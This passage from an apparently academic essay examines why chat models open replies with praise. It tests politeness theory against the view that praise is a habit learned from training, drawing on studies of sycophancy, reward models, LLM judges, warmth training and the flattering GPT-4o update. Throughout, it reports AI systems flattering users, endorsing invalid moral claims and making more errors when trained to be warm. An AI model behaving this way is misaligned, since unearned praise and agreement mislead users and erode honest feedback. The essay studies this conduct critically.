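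This is one of the few results that bear directly on openings. A single sympathetic sentence at the start can be enough for a reply to count as validating, even if the rest disagrees with the user. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes human answers that ELEPHANT marked as validating the user because they sympathised with someone else in the story. Such mistakes could make the human rate of 22% slightly too high.

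A chatbot might reply in either of two ways to a user who shouted at their sister. "It's understandable that you were upset, but shouting was wrong" softens a criticism, as the redress account predicts. "It's understandable that you were upset, and you did nothing wrong" gives face with no criticism to soften. Both count as validation, and ELEPHANT's totals combine them. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to know how often validation appears in replies that criticise the user and how often it appears in replies that don't.

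The test with two-sided conflicts doesn't settle the matter either. In the test's main form, the model may only answer that the user is or is not at fault, so it has no room to praise or soften. When it clears someone who was at fault, it agrees with them. Brown and Levinson could describe this as the safest of their five choices, leaving out the threatening act.

### No measure of how serious the threat is

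Cheng and colleagues borrow the concepts of positive and negative face from Brown and Levinson but leave out the weight formula. ELEPHANT does not score the distance between user and model, the user's power, or the seriousness of what the model has to say, so it can show that models often protect face, but not that they protect it more when the threat is greater.

Comparing the two collections of messages can't show whether the threat posed by bad news makes models validate users more. An honest reply to someone whom the forum blamed has to deliver bad news, while an honest reply to someone who wants to make friends usually doesn't. Validation was 50 points above the human rate in both collections, but the models' own rates may still be quite different, because people may comfort someone who is lonely more readily than someone who behaved badly. Even if the models' rates do differ, the cause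 could be the difference in topic rather than the threat.

The high scores also fit the training account. Cheng and colleagues found that, in datasets used for preference training, the replies people preferred contained more validation. A model could therefore learn to be warm without adjusting its warmth to anyone's face needs.

### Where praise should appear

The face-giving account makes its clearest prediction about replies with no bad news. Suppose three users write to a chatbot about cafés. One asks when the local planning office opens, another shares a sound but ordinary plan, and the third shares the same plan with the four-month mistake in it. The face-giving account predicts opening praise for both plans, because a plan reflects on the person who shares it, and little or none for the question about opening hours. The redress account predicts praise only for the plan with the mistake.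 If the chatbot replies "Great question!" to the user asking about opening hours, the most likely explanation is a habit from training, since the question hardly involves that user's self-image.

The sound plan has to be ordinary, because praise for a brilliant one could simply be accurate.

The face-giving account also predicts more praise when the user's self-image is more involved. A user who has dreamed of opening a café for ten years should get a warmer opening than one who wrote the same plan as a classroom exercise. This is hard to test with a flawed plan, because criticism would also hurt the dreamer more, so the redress account might predict more praise too. If the plan is sound and the reply contains no unwelcome advice, there is nothing to soften, so any extra praise for the dreamer would support the face-giving account.

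Some results fit this prediction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to users' moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of its replies on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. For GPT-5.4, the figure for moral reasoning was 53.9%. In one example, a user defended the morality of being a physician by writing that being there "seems better than walking away", and Claude called the answer "thoughtful and well-reasoned". People probably care more about seeming wise or good than about getting a chemistry exercise right, so praising their moral reasoning does more for their face.

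The difference may have other causes. A moral argument can nearly always be called thoughtful, whereas a chemistry answer is right or wrong, and models' training data may contain far more compliments on opinions than on calculations. The figures also count praise anywhere in a reply, not just at the start. A direct test would vary only how invested the user is in the subject, keep the subject the same, and check the first sentence for praise.

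## The third view: praise is a habit left by training and company instructions

A chatbot could praise the café plan without estimating how the user will feel or how bad the coming news is. On the training account, it only needs a tendency to start replies in a way that scored well during training. A compliment is short and fits the start of almost any reply.

This account also needs fewer assumptions. Chat models certainly go through preference training, but it is an open question whether they track anything like the weight of a threat. If training alone can produce opening praise, there is less reason to assume that the model also makes a social calculation.

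### How a small preference becomes a habit

A model can learn to open with praise before preference training. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it first trains a chat model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. If many of these replies open with praise, the new model learns to do the same, so one model can pass the habit to the next. Preference training then scores the model's own replies with several reward signals, some based on whether a reply is correct or safe and others on whether users like it.

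A slight preference in the scores can have a large effect by the end. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies that differ only in the first sentence, and choose the one with praise 55% of the time. Developers often turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write in this form:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

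A 55% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.20, so opening praise earns a bonus of 0.20. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best balance between the bonus and the penalty is:

new odds of praise = old odds × e^(bonus / penalty strength)

The odds are the chance of praise divided by the chance of no praise. If the model opened 10% of its replies with praise before this stage, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would raise that to 45%, and a weaker penalty of 0.05 would let it reach 86%. With no penalty, the model would eventually praise every user. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of the best balance. But they show that a 55% preference among raters need not lead to praise in 55% of replies, because training favours the higher-scoring reply even when its score is only slightly higher.

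Some training methods magnify small differences further. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used one in which the model writes several replies to the same message. The method subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight replies are equally good, but four open with praise and score 0.2 points higher. Those four receive a signal of +1 and the other four receive −1. A 2-point bonus for praise would produce the same signals. The bonus matters less when the replies also differ in substance, because those differences increase the standard deviation.

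Praise becomes a general habit only if it also spreads to messages for which raters never wanted it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how this could happen with agreement. If most users in a dataset make correct claims, raters will rightly prefer replies that agree with them, but the model may learn that agreement earns a reward even when the claim is wrong. Praise could spread in the same way. Raters might prefer "This is a strong plan" because the plans they saw were strong, and the model would then give the café user the same sentence despite the four-month mistake.

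A model can also learn a narrower habit, such as praising only before criticism, if raters rewarded that. How general the habit becomes depends on what raters prefer.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) made preference training a leading explanation of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five chat assistants and linked it to the human judgements used in training. Those assistants are now several generations old, but later researchers have looked for a human preference for sycophantic answers in newer and larger datasets.

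Cheng and colleagues used their ELEPHANT measures to compare replies that raters preferred with those they rejected. In 1,445 pairs of replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies contained validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless models, the figures were 5% and 4%. Both differences were statistically reliable but small. Preferred replies may also have been better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that raters chose them for their warmth.

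Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to isolating the preference. They wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote a reply to each question to make it more agreeable, then removed the agreeable language from that version, which left two replies with similar content. Three people judged each pair. The majority chose the more agreeable reply about half the time, so on average they had no preference.

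These pairs scored 74% on the team's measure of agreement between judges, and three people choosing at random would score about 75%, so there was no set of replies that everyone liked behind the average. The four reward models in the study favoured the agreeable replies about as often as the human judges did.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the training account. It concerns agreement and validation more than praise, because GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting were to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. But praise still appeared. One sample rewrite, about the benefits of exercise, begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then calls the question insightful.

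Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguished between preferences for deserved and undeserved agreement with the user. They scored replies in three collections of human judgements on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries.

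| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the idea that raters simply teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena fits the conclusion less well than the other two datasets, because its voters favoured agreement more strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid.

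As the user's claim became more consequential, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Two companies that trained similar models on different datasets could therefore end up with chatbots that have quite different habits, although none of these figures measures praise.

People may respond more warmly to approval when it concerns their own lives. In a separate paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. Some participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it, while others discussed a problem of their own with a chatbot. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants preferred the sycophantic models and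 were more likely to say they would use them again. The sycophantic replies took the user's side in the conflict, so participants may have liked the agreement rather than any praise. But if people also rate affirming replies more highly in everyday use, those ratings could push training towards affirmation even when paid raters show little preference for it.

### When a model grades the replies

Human preferences are only part of the explanation, because developers also use language models as judges. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three such judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable reply about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did. A developer who relied on these judges could train a model to be more agreeable than its users want.

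The wording of a judge's instructions can add to the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric, or set of grading criteria, for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

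The team then trained separate versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric and with a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to express the 20 values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. That gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 at the end. For all 20 values, the models trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on its opposite, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

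A judge's wording can therefore change a model's behaviour even if nobody sets out to reward flattery. The effect was modest, though, and the researchers had chosen the values to make it easy to find. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also measured unwarranted agreement rather than praise. A rubric that asks for supportive replies might well lead a judge to give "What a fantastic plan!" a higher score, but the experiment didn't test this.

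### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also train for warmth directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the warmer replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

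The training made the models warmer but less accurate. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and when the user stated a false belief, it was 11 points higher than the original models' rate. As a check, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so the warm style probably caused the increase in errors, rather than the extra training itself.

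The experiment supports the training account in one respect, since a style learned in one set of conversations can evidently spread to others. Training on a few thousand rewritten replies changed how models answered very different questions, including trivia questions that posed little threat to anyone's face. Ibrahim and colleagues did not count compliments, so it is unclear whether opening praise spreads as easily as errors and agreement do.

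But the effect varied with what users said about themselves. When a user expressed sadness, the gap in errors between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. A completely fixed habit would not change with the user's mood. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected warm training to change other social behaviour too, because in human writing warm language often appears alongside a reluctance to contradict people. A model that learns warm language may also learn when people use it. If so, training could give a model some of the pattern that politeness theory describes, without the model calculating distance, power and imposition when it replies.

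Standing instructions can have similar effects without retraining. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a test in which two models not trained for warmth received the same request for it as an instruction. Their errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, although the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training.

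### Praise as a company decision

The best-known example of training that changed a chatbot's manners is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. Users soon found it excessively flattering. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" in its notice about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

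OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

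This is strong evidence that training can change how much a model flatters. With the same plan and self-image, the café user could have received a much more flattering reply on 26 April than on 20 April. The episode is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment. OpenAI also described more than praise, saying the model had validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company gave no figures for how often the model opened with a compliment.

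A few months later, OpenAI deliberately added praise. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was too formal, so the company announced a warmer version. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said that these were not flattery and that its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's own forum, complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in replies.

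The complaint is only one person's impression, but the announcement is unusually direct evidence about opening praise. OpenAI named the kind of phrase people associate with the start of a reply and said it was responding to users' feedback about tone. It did not tie the phrases to criticism or refusals. "Good question" could still please users, as the face-giving account predicts, but the company had decided in advance that the model should say such things more often.

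Anthropic, by contrast, has used instructions to discourage opening praise. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it told the models never to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great or fascinating. The company presumably wrote the rule because the models opened this way too often, but the rule doesn't show how well they obeyed it. It made no exception for replies that then gave bad news, so it also forbade the compliment that the redress account predicts before a criticism.

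Companies continue to adjust tone with each release. OpenAI described its default model as "now warmer" in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), promised fewer unnecessary caveats in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and advertised a more natural conversational tone in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). None of these announcements mentions opening praise, but having fewer caveats matters for politeness theory because some caveats are hedges. If a new release hedges less with everyone, a researcher comparing it with an older one could mistake a change in house style for a response to the user.

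Different standing instructions may also explain why Klem and Peters found more face-saving in ChatGPT's app than through its developer interface.

### How to recognise a habit

The training account predicts that opening praise will vary little between users but a lot between model versions and between sets of instructions. If researchers send the same café plan twice, posing first as a nervous beginner and then as the owner of a restaurant chain, the replies should contain similar amounts of praise. If they send it to two versions of a model, or to one version with different instructions, the amounts could be very different.

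A difference between versions doesn't rule out the other accounts. Some people are more tactful than others, but even a blunt person may soften terrible news more than a minor complaint. Models could differ in the same way. Suppose an old version opens with praise in 20% of its replies to sound plans and 50% of its replies to flawed ones, and a new version does so in 60% and 90%. The update adds 40 points, as the training account predicts, but the flaw adds 30 points in both versions, as the redress account predicts. If both versions praised sound and flawed plans equally often, there would be no difference for the redress account to explain.

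Researchers could run a more revealing test by forbidding a model to open with praise, then asking it to assess the flawed café plan. If the praise had been softening the criticism, hedges or sympathy should replace it. If it had been giving the user face, approval might reappear later in the reply, and should do so for a sound plan as well. If it was only an opening habit, it should disappear and the rest of the reply should change little. The instruction would have to target praise alone, because a general request to be direct would also discourage hedging.

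The table compares the two accounts' predictions for opening praise. The face-giving predictions follow Lim's formula, which adds power and threat and subtracts distance. The training predictions are based on the assumption that the model learned a general habit of praise, regardless of the user or the threat. Without that assumption, the training account could also predict variation, because a model trained on replies that varied with the user or the threat could reproduce it.

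| What changes | Redress account | Face-giving account | Training account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply contains no threat | No praise | Praise if the user's self-image is involved | Praise if similar messages received it in training |
| The threat grows | More praise at first, then more hedging instead | More praise, starting from some praise with no threat | Little change |
| The user has more power | More praise at first, then more hedging and deference instead | More praise | Little change |
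| The user is more distant | More praise at first, then more hedging instead | Less praise | Little change |
| The company changes the model or its instructions | The overall level may change, but praise still depends on the threat | The overall level may change, but praise still depends on the user's self-image | Large change, whatever the threat or the user |

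## Does praise depend on how unwelcome the rest of the reply is?

If praise softens criticism, it should be more common in replies that contain criticism. The most direct test compares what people and chat models write about bad work with what they write about good work. This comparison is difficult because an honest assessment of good work is itself praise.

### How people mix praise and criticism

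In *Sugaring the pill*, Hyland and Hyland (2001) analysed the written feedback that two teachers gave to students of English as a second language over a whole course. They classified the comments as praise, criticism or suggestions. Praise was the most common, but the teachers often used it to soften a criticism or suggestion rather than just to respond to good work. They also softened many criticisms by hedging, asking questions, or presenting them as personal opinions.

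Hyland and Hyland also interviewed the teachers and recorded them thinking aloud, so the evidence about motives comes from more than the wording. Two teachers are too few to show how common the practice is. Some students failed to understand softened comments because they were too indirect. A café user who reads "great choice of site" could likewise miss how serious the warning about the four months is.

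Journal reviewers face a similar problem when they want changes to a paper. They commonly open by complimenting the paper as a whole and then turn to its faults, as the redress account predicts. But they may rely more on other ways of softening criticism. *‘Great work folks!’* (Sönmez and Akbas, 2023) used Brown and Levinson's strategies to code 220 published reviewers' reports, about 200,000 words in all. The reviewers gave compliments, but they softened their criticism mainly with negative politeness, the category that includes hedging.

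Teachers know their students, while reviewers often write to strangers, so Brown and Levinson would expect reviewers to hedge more. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams studied different kinds of writing and used different categories. Reviewers may also take more care when anyone can read their reports.

Praise and criticism can appear together often even if neither affects the other. If a teacher praises 80% of essays and criticises 90%, and decides on each separately, about 72% of the essays will receive both. To support the redress account, researchers therefore need to show that praise is more common with criticism than without it.

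### When a model praises every student

Some chat models praise so consistently that their praise can't become more frequent when the work is worse. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports that every model tested included general praise in each of the 35 pieces of feedback analysed. The praise could still become warmer or move to the start of the reply, but counting only whether praise is present would miss both changes.

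Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. The feedback mostly explained why an answer was right or wrong, but the exam platform's standing instructions also required the model to "consistently use positive, motivating language". If a correction began with a compliment, the compliment would look like redress, but the model could be encouraging every student, whether or not they had made a mistake.

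### Honest opinions of bad poems

A better test varies the quality of the work and keeps everything else the same. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, did this with short scenarios borrowed from research on a mathematical model of polite speech. In one, Jenny has written a poem and asks Karen, who knows a lot about poems, for her opinion. The scenario gives Karen's true opinion on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts. It may also give her the goal of being informative, making Jenny feel good, or both. With 13 situations, four ratings and four conditions (the three goals and no stated goal), there were 208 scenarios.

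In the first experiment, models chose from eight answers, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models' choices mostly resembled people's. For a performance worth no hearts, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative. When the goal was only to be informative, people often chose "was bad", but models sometimes kept the softer wording. None of the eight answers combined a compliment with a criticism, so the experiment shows that models soften bad news but doesn't show whether they use praise to do it.

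The second experiment let people and models write freely. Zhao and Hawkins recruited 156 people, who each wrote what the speaker would say in four scenarios. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were told to be as brief as possible, and each answered all 208 scenarios. This produced 624 replies from people and 624 from models. Another 156 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the speaker's goal was to be informative (72%) and weakest when the scenario stated no goal (about 58%).

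Extra praise doesn't seem to explain the preference. Zhao and Hawkins had two models label the politeness strategies in every reply, then checked and corrected the labels by hand. The replies people preferred used much the same mix of strategies as the ones they rejected.

#### Compliments before suggestions

When the work was poor, the models commonly wrote a compliment followed by a suggestion. One model's reply about a poem worth no hearts began "I loved the effort you put into your poem" and then said "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". The compliment is about Jenny's effort, which the rating doesn't cover, so the speaker can be kind without calling the poem good. Similarly, "A corner site near the station is a great choice" praises a part of the café plan that isn't the problem.

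This is some of the best evidence that models can produce the pattern in the redress account, and here the praise does come first. A human writer given the same scenario also opened with praise, writing "You are talented." But in this scenario Karen wanted both to inform Jenny and to make her feel good, so combining a compliment with a criticism was a natural way to follow the instructions. Zhao and Hawkins do not report how often models used the construction, or whether it was equally common when the scenario stated no goal.

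The model's reply also contains hedges, such as "I think" and "could use some". The strict version of Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that hedging will replace praise when a threat is serious enough. This reply combines the two, which Brown and Levinson allowed in 1987. However, criticism of a disappointing poem may be too mild to test what the theory predicts for the most serious threats.

#### Positive politeness rose with quality

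Across all the replies, both people and models used more positive politeness as the rating went up. This seems to be the opposite of what the redress account predicts, because the best work needs the least criticism.

Part of the rise comes from how Zhao and Hawkins labelled the replies. They counted positive words as positive politeness, and one of their examples is "It was absolutely amazing!" If Karen gives a poem three hearts and says so, her honest opinion counts as positive politeness even if she adds nothing to be polite. The rise therefore doesn't show that speakers softened bad news less. To test that, researchers would have to separate praise that states the speaker's real opinion from praise that accompanies a less favorable opinion.

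The mixture of strategies in replies varied with the rating. Zhao and Hawkins compared mixtures on a measure where zero means that two are identical. Replies about the worst and best work differed by 0.286, while human and model replies differed by only 0.023. Between neighbouring ratings, the biggest change was from two hearts to three, at 0.115, compared with 0.049 from none to one. Speakers may have changed their approach once there was nothing left to criticise, but the extra compliments in three-heart verdicts could also explain the result.

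Hedging is easier to interpret, because an honest verdict on excellent work doesn't require it. People used less negative politeness as the work improved, but models kept using a lot of it even for good work. Some of these hedges may have softened criticism. For a poem worth two hearts, one model wrote that "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places", while a human writer called it "pretty good". A poem worth three hearts leaves little criticism to soften, so hedges there look more like a habit. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training may have taught models to prioritize not imposing on people over being warm.

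The models in this experiment wrote lines for a character whose opinion they had been given, and the poem was Jenny's, not the user's. The results show that models can imitate how people might break bad news, but a model may behave differently when it has to form its own opinion of a user's plan and tell the user.

### Measuring praise against what the user has earned

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested models on work that users presented as their own. Their method, called SyPr, compares the praise in a reply with the praise the user's work deserves. Each of the 13,200 test cases combines an invented user, a message and a reply. The users range from five-year-olds to professors. In the maths, chemistry and economics cases, the user proposes an answer to a question, and half of the answers are wrong. In the others, the user makes a moral argument or shares a statement they consider profound.

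To measure praise, a model labels each sentence in the reply and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. The scores are added up separately for praise of the person, their effort and the result. A compliment therefore counts the same in the first sentence as in the last, and a long reply can score higher than a short one with the same opening.

To work out how much praise a user deserves, the method compares the quality of their work with their expected ability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the three types of praise, the fitted formula is:

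warranted praise = 3.22 / (1 + e^(1.34 − 4.23 × (quality − expected ability)))

Praise above this level is excess, and praise below it counts as zero excess. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three types. The table applies the formula to a maths question, using an expected ability of 0.10 for a five-year-old and 0.97 for a maths professor, and adds up the three types.

| User | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
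|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 8.90 | 1.42 |
| Maths professor | 2.22 | 0.04 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the formula to their own judgements of whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the method also judged replies, and they agreed with each other moderately well (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less with the researchers (0.45), so other people might differ on which praise is excessive.

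The formula doesn't account for whether the reply contains a criticism. If a model tells the professor "You've set this up beautifully, but the answer is 72", almost all of the compliment counts as excess, though a tactful person might consider it ordinary politeness. A high score can therefore mean that a model flatters for no reason or that it softens its corrections, and the two accounts differ on which is happening.

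#### Praise varied less than merit

Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the cases into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, the average rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest. The praise that the model gave ranged only from 0.43 to 1.87. The other three models praised more overall but showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Average praise given, across the ten groups |
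|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43–1.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51–2.06 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.81–2.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.29–3.06 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that praise depends only weakly on merit. The training account predicts something like this, because a model with a general habit of praising would give some praise to nearly everyone. 68% of GPT-5.4's replies and 88% of DeepSeek's contained some praise.

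The contrast with warranted praise is less striking than it appears from the numbers. Each sentence scores at most 1, so a reply would need at least nine sentences of praise to reach 8.12, and few people would think a child deserves that much for getting a sum right. The fitting procedure did little to prevent such high values, because it penalised a formula for classing acceptable praise as excessive but not for allowing more praise than anyone would give. The figures for the praise that the models gave are more reliable, and for GPT-5.4 the highest group average was still more than four times the lowest.

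The groups with the weakest work didn't receive the most praise. This suggests that redress isn't the main reason for praise, since those users needed the most correction. As in the hearts experiment, though, part of the difference between groups comes from how the researchers counted praise. They counted "That's correct" as mild praise, so a right answer could earn some just because the model confirmed it. A model could soften every correction with a compliment and still score higher for praise on correct answers if it confirmed those at length.

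### Moral arguments and chemistry answers

The differences between subjects were much larger. The 53.9% rate of excessive praise in GPT-5.4's replies to moral arguments and the rates near zero for Claude in economics and chemistry come from the automatic scores. The researchers' own judgements of a smaller sample show the same divide:

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |
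| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| School maths | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| "Profound" statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral arguments | 49.6% | 29.6% |

The low rates for chemistry and economics count against a simple version of the redress account. Half of the users' answers were wrong, so a good reply had to correct those. If the two models had regularly opened their corrections with warm compliments, many of the compliments would have been excessive, especially for users who should have known the answer. Evidently the models rarely opened corrections this way.

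Brown and Levinson could reply that correcting a wrong answer in a chemistry quiz is only a minor threat, so their theory predicts that a speaker will do it without redress. Criticising someone's moral reasoning is a greater threat, because it may imply that they are thoughtless or unkind. On this view, praise is more common where criticism would hurt, as the theory predicts.

This explanation works only if the replies to moral arguments contained criticism, which Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure. If a model calls a shallow argument "thoughtful and well-reasoned" and then explains what it overlooks, that would support the redress account. If the model only expands the argument, the face-giving account explains the praise better, because the reply contains no criticism to soften.

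Moral arguments may also be easier to compliment than wrong answers on a chemistry quiz because nobody can mark them right or wrong. The kind of praise that models gave supports this. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted praise by what was being praised, insight, such as originality or depth, was the most common category and the one where praise was most often excessive. Excessive praise for insight appeared in 17–43% of replies, depending on the model, compared with 4–5% for praise of an achievement such as solving a problem. In one case, Claude replied to a string of impressive but nearly meaningless words by calling the tension between two of them "genuinely interesting".

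Threat and checkability go together in these subjects, but researchers could separate them by comparing two replies to the café user. One corrects a mistake in adding up the costs, which can be checked but threatens a plan the user cares about. The other criticises a dull colour for the awning, which is a matter of taste and hardly matters. If praise depends on how threatening the reply is, it should appear more often before the correction to the costs. If models praise more freely where nobody can prove them wrong, it should appear more often before the comment on the awning.

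### Adding "What do you think?"

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested each message in two versions, one of which ended with "What do you think?" The extra question made excessive praise more common in all four models:

| Model | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

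The users and the quality of their work stayed the same, so this is stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison between subjects. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the models may take the question as a sign that the user wants reassurance. That fits the face-giving account, because the question draws attention to the user's wish for approval.

The redress account makes two opposing predictions about what happens when a user asks for an opinion. Someone who asks has agreed to hear one, so criticism should threaten them less and need less softening. But asking also makes criticism more likely. The café user's original message only announces a plan, and a model could respond by helping with the lease. If the user adds "What do you think?", the model has to judge the plan and may have bad news to soften.

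A simpler explanation is that people who ask for an evaluation get more evaluation, good and bad. The scoring doesn't allow for this, because the same amount of praise counts as deserved whether or not the user asked what the model thought. Counting criticisms in the two versions would help. Redress would be the better explanation if the question increased praise only in replies that also became more critical, but not if praise increased in replies with no criticism.

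When asked for its opinion, Claude praised slightly less often overall, but more of its replies contained excessive praise. An instruction to avoid all praise could therefore remove many accurate compliments along with the excessive ones.

### Praise before a correction

For the redress account, the most important comparison is between replies that correct a wrong answer and replies that confirm a right one. Vennemeyer and colleagues give no separate figures for these, but their totals allow a rough estimate. In maths, chemistry and economics, between 55% and 60% of GPT-5.4's replies contained some praise, depending on how able the user seemed. Half of the users' answers were right. Even if every reply to a right answer contained praise, at least 5% of all replies must have contained praise and responded to a wrong answer, which is one in ten of the replies to wrong answers.

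The true figure could be much higher, because some replies to right answers probably contained no praise. It could also be lower, since the labels the model gave to sentences differed from the human labels about 14% of the time. The estimate also doesn't show whether praise such as "Your method was sound" opened the reply or followed the correction.

Researchers could settle this with the data released by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which pair the same user and question with both a right and a wrong answer. They would need to count compliments only in the first sentence or two of each reply, leaving out remarks such as "That's correct" that only state whether the answer is right. If the remaining compliments were more common before corrections than before confirmations, that would be direct evidence of redress, but if they were equally common, the corrections would not explain them.

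## Does praise depend on the user's power?

Brown and Levinson's theory predicts less praise and more hedging and deference as the user's power over the speaker grows. The face-giving account predicts instead that the most powerful users will receive the most praise. People with less power tend to write more politely, but most of the research measures politeness as a whole, not praise specifically. Studies of chat models have mostly varied expertise rather than power.

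### Power and politeness between people

People usually know their boss less well than their colleagues and may ask the two for different things, so everyday conversation rarely shows the effect of power alone. To separate these factors, the psychologists Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang varied power, distance and imposition in the same experiments, reported in *Interpersonal underpinnings of request strategies* (1992). People worded requests more politely when the hearer had more power, as the theory predicts. But a request mainly threatens negative face, and the natural remedy for that is hedging, so the result is only indirect evidence about praise before a criticism.

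Lim and Bowers (1991) studied praise more directly by dividing face-work into solidarity, approbation (showing approval) and tact. Speakers did less face-work when they had more power, but closeness was the strongest predictor of all three types. In Lim's earlier experiment with small talk, students gave a professor more approval than a classmate, and much more deference. Deference can therefore accompany approval instead of replacing it, at least when the speaker has no bad news to deliver.

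### Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

Larger studies use messages that people sent each other online. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) collected requests from Wikipedia's editors and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each of nearly 11,000 requests for politeness. The team trained a program on these ratings, then used it to score about 400,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

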